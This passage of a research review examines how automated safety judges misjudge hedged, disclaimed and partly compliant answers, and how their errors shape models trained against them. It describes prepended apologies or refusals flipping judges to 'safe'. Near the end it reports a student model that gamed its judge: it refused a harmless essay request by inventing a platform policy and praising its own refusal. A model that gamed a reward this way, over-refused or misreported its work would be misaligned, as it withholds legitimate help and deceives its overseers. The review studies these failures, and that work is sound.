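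To test for cause and effect, the researchers computed a direction for harmfulness by subtracting one average from another:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's activation at the end of the instruction in prompt $x$, $H$ is a set of harmful prompts and $B$ is a set of harmless ones. A refusal direction is computed by a similar subtraction at the later position, between prompts the model refuses and prompts it accepts. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions.

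Adding either direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each direction represented. Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it unchanged. For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", which fits the idea that this direction makes refusal words more likely whatever the question is.

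That is also a weakness of the experiment. In the comments on an online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce refusal words. The case for a separate representation of harm doesn't depend on this point.

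Mishra and colleagues retested the finding on 15 open models. They took prompts that one model refused and another answered, and checked whether each model's harm score matched its decision to refuse or answer. Their statistic is 0 for a score that is the same in every model, and about 0.45 for a model's own probability of opening with a refusal. For the harm score, it was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply, so the two positions do carry different information.

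But the harm score was a poor detector. Mishra and colleagues tested it on harmful requests reworded to look innocent and harmless ones reworded to look alarming. At the same number of false alarms, the score caught 23% of the harmful prompts and the models' own refusals caught 32%. Even a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked the prompts better than the score did. The score just before the reply caught 44%, though the median gain within a single model was smaller, about 7 percentage points. That score mostly tracked the decision to refuse, and part of its advantage came from refusals that the phrase search had missed.

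Recognition of harm can also come too late. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found activations linked to harm in Llama and Qwen models while they were writing harmful answers, even when no such activations had appeared as the models read the request.

A student trained under weak supervision could learn its supervisor's harm labels well and still answer harmful requests. Burns and colleagues found that correct distinctions can be easier to read from a student's activations than from its output. The training therefore also has to connect the student's recognition of harm to what it writes.

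That connection may have side effects, because the signal for refusing harmful requests overlaps with the signal for refusing unanswerable ones. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one prompt about something fictional or unknowable, one asking for something harmful or private, and an answerable near-copy of each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were similar, with a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A classifier trained on safety refusals detected refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals from ignorance detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Differences between the reasons for refusing became prominent only in later layers.

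Son and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of refusal. Models trained on safety first lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy, and reversing the order largely prevented this. A weak supervisor that teaches a student to refuse too often might therefore make it less willing to answer ordinary factual questions, though nobody has tested this with weak labels.

### The same words in different conversations

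Whether an answer is right also depends on who is asking and why. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical values for igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the other stated the purpose a little more bluntly. The values would be equally useful to an attacker either way, so o3 had responded to the apparent intent in the wording rather than the danger of its own answer.

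Conversely, identical answers can deserve different labels. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model may give a broad overview of car thieves' common methods. But if the user has stated a clear intent to do harm, the model should politely decline, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. So the safe completion in the table suits a question about keyless cars from an anonymous user, but not the same question from a user who wrote two messages earlier that they want to steal their neighbor's car. A supervisor that sees only the last message cannot tell these cases apart.

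Models respond to stated motives. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 45 neutral requests, each with a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, a user asking for classic jokes was either compiling a humor book or planning to reuse the jokes in ways that might offend people. The models often complied when the motive was harmless and used various kinds of refusal when it was malicious. This is an easy test because real users with bad intentions have little reason to state them so clearly.

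### What users prefer and what developers ask for

Zheng and colleagues also studied how people react to being refused. They asked 480 participants in the United States to imagine having a given motive, read a chatbot's prepared answer and rate it, which produced 3,840 ratings. The answers were a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal with an offer of related information, a vague answer with no stated refusal, and full help. The researchers call the vague answer "partial compliance", but it withholds the useful specifics, so it is closer to a hedged refusal.

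Participants liked full help best, whatever their motive, so user satisfaction alone would be a dangerous guide to safety. Among the refusals, they preferred the vague answer. Compared with full help, it lowered ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Motive made almost no difference to the ratings, and the best predictor was whether the answer matched what participants expected. Participants were playing a role for a few minutes and had no real need for the information, so generalities may have satisfied them more easily.

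Developers want models to be more open than that. Yuan and colleagues trained OpenAI's models to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion, and a courteous refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's guidelines for model behavior, organized around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, which seems to rule out presenting a partial answer as a complete one. A new subsection explains how models should use earlier conversation and other context to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz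 (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Claude should not give a deliberately weaker answer while implying that it is its best. It doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it should be open about the fact that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

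By that standard, the vague answer that Zheng's participants liked best is a bad refusal, because it conceals that anything is missing. The closest honest alternative in the study openly declined and offered related information. Participants rated it below the vague answer but above the flat refusal, so declining openly probably loses some goodwill, though far less than a flat refusal does.

The rankings differed again when Zheng and colleagues scored the same five kinds of answer with five reward models and GPT-4o. These automated judges often ranked the vague answer last among the refusals, and several ranked the flat refusal first when the motive was malicious. A student trained on their scores would learn to avoid concealment, but it could also learn to give the kind of refusal that people like least.

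## How do weak judges misread hedged and partly compliant answers?

Automated judges also make two kinds of plain mistakes about safety. They pass a harmful answer as safe (missed harm) or mark a safe answer as harmful (a false alarm).

Weak judges may pass hedged or partly compliant answers that are harmful and flag ones that are safe. In the car-theft example, a judge that mistakes the opening apology for a refusal will pass the theft instructions that follow. A judge that reacts to the topic may mark the safe completion as harmful, even though it gives a thief no usable steps.

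### How often judges make each error

A judge's two error rates are

$$m = P(\text{judged safe} \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad f = P(\text{judged harmful} \mid \text{safe})$$

where $m$ is the rate of missed harm and $f$ the rate of false alarms. Accuracy mixes the two, so a judge can be right most of the time and still miss half of the harmful answers.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) measured both rates for four open models built to judge safety. The test set had 100 answers, half of them harmful by the majority vote of three people. A language model then rewrote each answer as a list, a news item or a story, keeping its meaning. New human labels matched the old ones on at least 99% of the rewritten answers, so an ideal judge would hardly have changed its verdicts. The story style had the largest effect.

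| Judge | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, as a story | False alarms, original | False alarms, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

ShieldGemma judged 70% of the original answers correctly but missed half of the harmful ones. The story style made three of the judges miss more harm and raise fewer false alarms, so part of the change is a general shift toward "safe", much as changing a system prompt can shift how readily a model refuses. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly the other way. The sample is small. Each harmful answer counts for two percentage points, and WildGuard's rise in missed harm comes from only five answers. Lists changed missed harm by at most two points for any judge.

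### Apologies and disclaimers

Answers to harmful requests rarely have a story-like style, but they often contain apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how much an apology alone sways a judge. They took answers to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and copied each answer, adding only an opening apology. Eleven judges then saw the original and the copy together and had to say which was safer or call a tie, which was always the right response. Each judge's score was its net preference, the percentage of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over both orders of presentation.

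GPT-4 Turbo's net preference was +97, meaning it chose the copy with the apology almost every time. GPT-4o scored +83, GPT-4o mini +76 and Claude 3 Haiku +67. Only Command R Plus came close to a tie, at −2, while the smaller Command R preferred the copy without the apology, at −49.

The effect shrank when the judges compared answers from two different models, presumably because those answers also differed in content. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by between −8 and +15 percentage points, depending on the judge. In these more realistic pairs, the order of the two answers could matter even more than the apology. Claude 3 Haiku favored the second answer so strongly that order shifted the results by 29 points. Judging each pair twice, once in each order, can reduce order bias.

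Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal a bias toward apologies. In many test sets, most safe answers are refusals that contain an apology, and few harmful answers contain one. A judge that only looked for apologies would agree with people most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less swayed by features like apologies. Agreement was modest, between 62% and 71%, and below 60% for every judge on self-harm.

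A preference between two copies is also weaker evidence of missed harm than it seems, because a judge could prefer the apologetic copy and still label both unsafe. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, closed this gap in September 2026 with a test that asked for a safe or unsafe label. They used 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from older models and added fixed sentences before or after them without changing a character of the original. Their measure for harmful answers is the flip rate

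$$F = P\big(J(y^{+}) = \text{safe} \;\big|\; y \text{ harmful},\; J(y) = \text{unsafe}\big)$$

where $J$ is the judge's label, $y$ the original answer and $y^{+}$ the same answer with the added text. Every flip is therefore a new case of missed harm. To separate flips from noise, the researchers also measured how often a judge changed its label when it saw the same input again.

When a stated refusal preceded the harmful text, GPT-4o mini reversed its verdict on 19.9% of the answers it had correctly called unsafe, compared with a noise level of 0.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its verdict on 0.4%. Llama Guard 4, a classifier that companies use as a filter, did so on 8.3%, and on 12.3% when the added text claimed an educational purpose. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, built for the same job, never exceeded its noise level. The added refusal also presented the harmful text as hypothetical, so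 the refusal may not explain the whole effect.

GPT-4o mini, which appears in both studies, strongly preferred apologetic copies in one but kept most of its labels in the other when a refusal was added. Ordinary disclaimers, which don't claim to refuse, had even less effect, flipping 2.8% of its labels. They sometimes made other judges more accurate. With a disclaimer added, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful answers it had missed, perhaps because the warning drew attention to the danger.

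GPT-4o mini flipped on 46% of the disinformation answers but on none of the 17 about malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends in more easily with harmful prose than with code.

A shorter rubric cut GPT-4o mini's flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. The first rubric had already instructed the judge to put content before tone and to count a refusal followed by usable detail as unsafe. The shorter one, modeled on StrongREJECT, a method for scoring answers to forbidden requests, instructed it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to check only for specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. This may have slightly increased false alarms. When a lecture about danger followed a refusal, the judge wrongly changed its label to unsafe for 2.3% of refusals, against 0.4% under the first rubric, though the difference could be due to chance.

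Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o mini helped much less than changing its instructions, lowering the flip rate only to 18.2%. The mistake was mostly systematic, so the judge usually repeated it.

### Safe answers marked as harmful

Those additions seldom made a language-model judge call a refusal unsafe. Judges raise many more false alarms on the answers that Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The answers came from four open models responding to 100 harmful requests, under conditions meant to weaken the models' refusals. A classifier trained for StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, and people then rated only the answers that scored above 0.5. They used a five-level scale that corresponds roughly to the kinds of answer in the car-theft example.

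| Level | Human rating | Closest kind of answer | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit refusal with an explanation | Hard refusal | Harmless |
| 2 | Indirect refusal that redirects or leaves things out | Hedged refusal | Harmless |
| 3 | Some relevant information, with caveats or gaps | Partial compliance | Harmful |
| 4 | Mostly complies but adds reservations | Disclaimed compliance | Harmful |
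| 5 | Full compliance | Full compliance | Harmful |

Of 6,642 answers that the classifier had flagged as harmful, people rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so about 78% of the flags were false. The raters counted instructions as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice, so a stricter definition of harm is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

When harmful answers are rare, even a good judge produces mostly false flags, so the 78% figure doesn't mean that the classifier flags 78% of safe answers. The study sampled many answers per request, in some cases up to 10,000, and nearly all were harmless. Suppose a judge misses 4% of harmful answers and flags 12% of safe ones, as Llama Guard 3 did on the original answers in the study by Eiras and colleagues. If 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, it flags 96 harmful answers and 1,188 safe ones, so only about 7% of its flags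 are correct.

Hedging can't explain all the false flags either. Each level had fewer answers than the one before, so more than half of the harmless answers, over 2,600, were at level 1, which is defined as explicit refusal. Some of these may have been garbled text, which has no level of its own on the scale.

Schwinn and colleagues then gave four other judges a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Eiras and colleagues had found the same classifier right on 83% of their sample.

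The selection of answers explains much of that difference. One classifier had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the newer study, and similar judges probably respond to the same surface features. The result therefore shows how judges can fail on hard cases, but it is little evidence of their accuracy on ordinary answers. It also mainly concerns false alarms, because nobody rated the harmful answers that the first classifier had passed.

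Safe completions are also hard to place on the human scale. The answer about signal-blocking pouches gives some relevant information but leaves out what a thief would need. A rater could put it at level 2 because it redirects, or at level 3 because it partly complies, and that choice determines whether the answer counts as harmful. A judge trained to match such ratings could learn to classify careful, helpful answers as harmful.

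### Partial answers and the word "refusal"

Judges that sort answers into refused and complied have the same difficulty. The instructions in *CompOrca* (2026), which labels a large set of training conversations, define a refusal as declining "in whole or in substantial part" and compliance as attempting the request "even partially". An answer that delivers half of what the user wanted fits both definitions, so the judge has to choose. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has a yes-or-no prompt that counts partial fulfilment as compliance, and a separate five-point scale that distinguishes partial compliance from declining but offering other help. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* adds an "ambiguous" label for replies that only ask the user to clarify a harmless request.

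When researchers have compared weak judges with people, the judges have often mislabeled compliant answers as refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check on 100 answers, most of them chosen because a judge was likely to get them wrong. Its two judges agreed with each other on 89 answers, and the study's human annotator gave the same label to 81 of those (91%). In seven of the other eight, the judges labeled the answer a refusal and the annotator labeled it compliant.

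*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found the same tendency in a panel of three judges. The panel matched the majority of three human annotators on 45 of 50 answers. It called the other five refusals when the majority did not, but the annotators had split two to one on each. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), people also disagreed about some answers that WildGuard had labeled as refusals. These answers asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then gave partial help. Some of the apparent judge error is therefore disagreement about what counts as a refusal, which a more capable judge can't remove.

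Instructions can also cause the opposite error. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested models on harmless prompts that sound dangerous and noticed answers that seemed to comply but avoided the question. Some offered vague alternatives, and others refused and then gave generic suggestions. Kim and Kim call this pseudo-compliance, which is a form of over-refusal when the prompt is harmless.

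Their comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. If two raters each call 90% of answers refusals, $p_e$ is 82%, so kappa is 0 at 82% agreement and 1 at full agreement.

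Kim and Kim gave the same judge, Llama 3.3 70B, two sets of instructions. The looser set, meant for harmful prompts, counted pseudo-compliance as compliance, while the stricter set counted it as refusal. Five graduate students labeled 550 answers to harmless prompts by the strict rule. The judge's agreement with their labels (kappa) was 0.81 with the strict instructions and 0.48 with the loose ones, compared with 0.60 for WildGuard. The gap between the two sets of instructions shows how much a rule for borderline answers can change the labels. It doesn't show that the loose judge understood the answers less well, because the strict judge's advantage comes partly from sharing the students' definition.

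They also show that an easy validation test proves little about how a judge will handle harder answers. With the looser instructions, the judge had earlier classified 118 of 120 answers correctly, but half of those 120 were clear refusals and half were clear compliance. On answers that avoided the question, it often disagreed with people.

A precise rule and worked examples seem to help. Li and colleagues' GPT-5.5 judge matched human labels of full, partial or no compliance on 95 of 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.857. Its instructions followed the human annotators' codebook and included 25 coded examples. Two annotators using the codebook had agreed on all 100 actions, after three rounds of revising the categories. The judge's score isn't directly comparable with Kim and Kim's, since the models, answers and labels all differed. Also, 77 of the 100 answers were non-compliant, so a judge that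 always gave that label would have been right 77% of the time.

### Refusal is easier to judge than harm

Judges agree more about whether a model refused than about whether its answer was safe. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B to label over 7 million answers from 21 open models as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (kappa 0.847), and their over-refusal rates for the tested models correlated at 0.99. For harmful compliance, the correlation was only 0.356. Disagreements clustered on answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning at the start.

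The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how this affects measured rates. On a test of hateful language, the judges' estimates of its over-refusal were close, at 8.61% and 8.71%, but their estimates of its harmful compliance differed tenfold, at 0.11% and 1.12%. Many models had harmful compliance rates near zero, though, and a few disputed answers can greatly change a correlation between such small numbers.

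Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, separated the questions further, asking six judges for yes-or-no answers about refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanations, warnings and cultural sensitivity. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. For English requests about violence and similar harms, alpha was 0.90 for refusal and 0.60 for safety. For requests for financial and other regulated advice or automated decisions, alpha for safety was −0.04, no better than chance, even though raw agreement was 74%.

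One reason is that the judges seemed to apply different policies. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice answers as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were more lenient. Under a policy that allows general financial information, many of those labels would be false alarms. But some answers gave a prediction, such as a likely credit score, without any warning, so Haiku may sometimes have been right. The study had no human labels to check its judgments against.

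Wording also changed the verdicts of individual judges. The researchers had each advice answer rewritten in ten ways, some more cautious and some more enthusiastic, without changing its facts or overall assessment. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both versions the same safety label in only 78% of comparisons. A manual review found that the same judge was better at noticing suitable content than missing content. This matters for partial answers because they leave something out by definition.

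*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested models on translation and summarization and used three judges to score the answers. The judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused (kappa of about 0.98) and fairly well on whether it had added a disclaimer (0.75 to 0.80). The study also tried to measure whether a model had sanitized the material, but dropped the measure because the judges were too inconsistent. Refusals and disclaimers are visible in the answer itself, whereas to detect sanitizing, a judge must compare the answer with what the user asked for and find what the model left out.

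Asking about refusal, harm and disclaimers separately at least keeps these difficulties apart. A reply that complies with a disclaimer can then count as both harmful and disclaimed, and a safe completion need not count as a refusal. Other languages may also require a question about comprehension. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and found that they often failed to help with unsafe prompts because their replies were linguistically inadequate. A judge that checks only whether the user got help would count these replies as refusals.

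### Graded scores

A graded scale could score partial answers separately, but only if the judge can tell the middle levels apart. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to score answers from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal). On 300 answers in ten languages, GPT-5.2's kappa with two human evaluators was 0.80 and 0.83. But most scores in the full study were at the extremes, and the main analysis reduced the scale to safe and unsafe. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 handles hedged or partial answers. Because the top score describes a refusal, it is also unclear how to score an answer that is both safe and helpful.

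On harder answers, Schwinn and colleagues found no consistent relationship between judges' scores and the five-level human ratings, and moving the cutoff between safe and harmful didn't help much. They calculated the chance that one judge would score a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B's output, this chance ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how they had obtained the answers. If a judge orders answers that badly, giving it more scoring levels mostly adds false precision.

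### Juries and larger judges

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. If three judges each have an error rate $e$ and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

With $e = 0.2$, the majority's error rate is 0.104, about half that of a single judge. If the judges always make the same mistakes, it stays at 0.2.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried to get closer to independence by choosing judges with opposing biases. Their best jury combined Command R Plus, which the added apology hardly affected, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which favored opposite positions when comparing two answers. This jury was much less sensitive to such features than most individual judges, but it still favored apologies because two of its three members did. Their juries agreed with people about as well as, or better than, the best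 single judges.

The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shared many mistakes. One was right on 54% of the balanced set but on only 17% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, the two figures would have been roughly the same. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong, and averaging their scores did not clearly help. Agreement within a jury is therefore weak evidence that a disputed kind of answer is safe. In the court study, the judges agreed so well about refusals that voting changed almost nothing, mainly removing disclaimer labels that only one judge had given.

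Using a larger judge helps less consistently. In most of the model families that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, the larger model agreed more with people. In the realistic comparisons, an added apology shifted Llama 3 70B's judgments by 6 points, compared with 12 for the 8B version, and Claude 3 Sonnet's by 4, compared with 10 for Haiku. But GPT-4 Turbo, one of the most capable judges in the study, shifted the most, by 15 points. Among the specialized judges that Eiras and colleagues tested, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 missed far less harm than the slightly larger ShieldGemma.

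Zhou and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized general models because of cost, so their results don't show how today's strongest models respond to an added refusal. At least for GPT-4o mini, a better rubric removed most of the errors without a larger model. A trainer with a small budget can run a similar test by adding a disclaimer to answers with known labels and counting how many verdicts change.

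A capable judge with detailed instructions can still struggle with safe completions. GPT-5.5 matched the human labels less often when Li and colleagues asked whether a refusal also gave substantive help of another kind, agreeing on 64 of 77 refusals (83%, kappa 0.605). That label distinguishes a reply that explains how to protect a car from one that only offers to talk about something else.

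## How do a judge's mistakes become the student's behaviour?

The studies described so far measured judges on answers that researchers had collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers, and training makes it write more of those that score well, including any that the judge scores highly by mistake. A judge's error rate can therefore rise during training even though the judge doesn't change.

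A judge's high accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not limit the harm after training, because accuracy is an average over that set. A judge may be wrong only about one kind of answer, which makes up a thousandth of the set, but it will be wrong every time if the student learns to write only that kind.

### A worked example

At the optimum of reward training with a drift penalty, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score.

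Take one harmful request, with $\beta = 0.25$ and a judge that mostly falls for disclaimers and is lukewarm about safe completions.

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Judge's score | Share after training | Correct score | Share after training on correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 1 | 81.8% | 1 | 70.9% |
| Safe completion | 20% | 0.6 | 6.6% | 1 | 28.3% |
| Disclaimed compliance | 10% | 0.9 | 11.0% | 0 | 0.3% |
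| Full compliance | 20% | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 0.5% |

For the refusal, 0.5 times $e^{1/0.25}$ is 27.3. The products for all four rows add up to 33.4, so the refusal's share is 27.3 divided by 33.4, or 81.8%.

Suppose the judge labels every answer that scores above 0.5 as safe. It labels 90% of the student's answers correctly before training and 89% afterwards, but the share of harmful answers it misses rises from 33% to 95%. After training, it labels 0.6% of answers as harmful, when 11.6% are.

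Training still helped, since 30% of answers were harmful at the start. But correct scores would have reduced the harmful share to 0.8% and made safe completions more common. With this judge, the share of safe completions fell by two thirds, and they became rarer than disclaimed compliance.

Whether further training helps depends on which answer the judge ranks first. Here the judge ranks the refusal first, so with a much weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) disclaimed compliance would shrink to 2.6%. If the judge had scored disclaimed compliance at 1.1, just above a refusal, the share of harmful answers would fall from 30% to 22% at $\beta = 0.25$ and then rise to 60% at $\beta = 0.05$.

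### Random and systematic errors

Let $\varepsilon(x,y)$ be the amount by which the judge overrates an answer. The policy it produces is then

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^*(y \mid x)\; e^{\,\varepsilon(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy that an accurate judge would have produced. An error that is the same for every answer cancels out. An error tied to one kind of answer does not: overrating disclaimed compliance by 0.9 multiplies its odds by about 37.

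Random mistakes do much less damage than systematic ones. Suppose a judge scores safe answers 1 and harmful answers 0, but reverses each verdict with probability 0.2, regardless of the answer. Safe answers then average 0.8 and harmful ones 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The student learns more slowly but still in the right direction, because it can't make reversals more likely by changing how it writes.

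*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested noisy labels on general chat answers. A 70-billion-parameter reward model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained small reward models on its choices. When they added noise that reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, the best achievable quality still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way as without the noise, though the results fit that pattern a little less closely. This noise was also mild, because it mostly reversed labels on pairs that were nearly tied.

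Safety judges' mistakes are often systematic. GPT-4o mini, for example, mostly repeated its errors about added refusals. A student can learn to trigger a mistake that recurs this consistently.

### Reward overoptimization

Researchers call it overoptimization when a student's score keeps rising while the quality the score was meant to measure falls. An early systematic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the study used a "gold" reward model in place of people to label data for other reward models. Those models then guided either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, where a model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

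The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, $d$ measures how far the student has drifted from its starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is gone by $d = e^{a/b}$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train directly on preference pairs.

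Selecting answers can exploit a judge's mistakes even without training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined attackers who sample an answer many times and keep the one that a judge rates most harmful. Much of this method's apparent success came from judges wrongly rating harmless answers as harmful.

### Training against safety judges

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used safety judges to reward two student models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability and writes no text. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the judge's probability that the student's answer was harmful. On harmless prompts, it was one minus the probability that the answer was a refusal.

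In a check before training, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe with at least 93% confidence, and it never flagged a safe answer as harmful with that much confidence. All of its confident errors could therefore teach a student to give harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each missed about half of those 30 answers.

During training, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b also judged the students' answers, without affecting the reward. By Qwen3Guard's count, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, although the fall in four of them could have been noise. These answers mostly declined more slowly than the harm Jev detected. In one Llama run, harmful answers to harmful prompts fell from 13.9% to 4.0%, while those that Jev confidently passed fell only from 1.7% to 1.3%, so their share of the harm rose from an eighth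 to a third. In the worked example, too, training first removes the harm that the judge can detect.

Lee and colleagues then replaced Jev's probability with a bare 1 for safe or 0 for harmful. Confidently passed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one Llama run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. In the worked example, the same change gives disclaimed compliance the full score of 1, and its share rises to 12.4%, above where it started. The students still looked safer on HarmBench, where attack success fell from 29% to 16–17%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the problem.

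The most direct evidence about refusals comes from two runs with WildGuard as the judge. In one run, the share of answers that WildGuard confidently passed but gpt-oss-120b labelled harmful rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. The other run showed a smaller rise that could have been noise. Most of these harmful answers opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. There was almost no change when Qwen3Guard labelled the answers instead, and it labelled only 18 of 310 such answers from late in training as unsafe.

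People have not checked those answers. Two annotators did check 200 answers from two of the Jev runs. Among the answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, they labeled only 13% as harmful. They agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.21). The percentages of passed harm are therefore probably too high, and some of the answers counted as harmful are borderline cases that people also find hard to judge.

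A judge can also affect how the student responds to requests on which the judge made no mistake. The formula treats each request separately, but a network that learns to refuse one request may also refuse similar ones. On OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts, the Qwen student's refusal rate rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in another, even though its training had rewarded it for answering such prompts. The Llama student's refusal rate on the same prompts fell.

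### Refusing in order to score well

Students can exploit refusals. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the quality scores that gpt-oss-120b gave to general chat answers, then trained students against those judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

On a fixed test set, judges that reasoned and judges that didn't performed similarly. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878 against 0.859). But when students were trained against judges that didn't reason, their scores from those judges became near-perfect while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge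 a rubric for each request didn't prevent it either, though it raised the judge's agreement to 0.897.

The Llama student trained against the smaller, reasoning judge also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b by misleading it. When asked for an essay on which habits a person should change to succeed, the student refused, citing a platform policy. It then marked its answer as finished, praised the refusal as correct and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. With this strategy, the student also won about 90% of comparisons in a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

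Here the student learned from reward to refuse harmless requests. It also fooled gpt-oss-120b, one of the two models that Lee and colleagues used to check their results, which shows the risk of using a stronger model as the final standard.

### Evidence from other tasks

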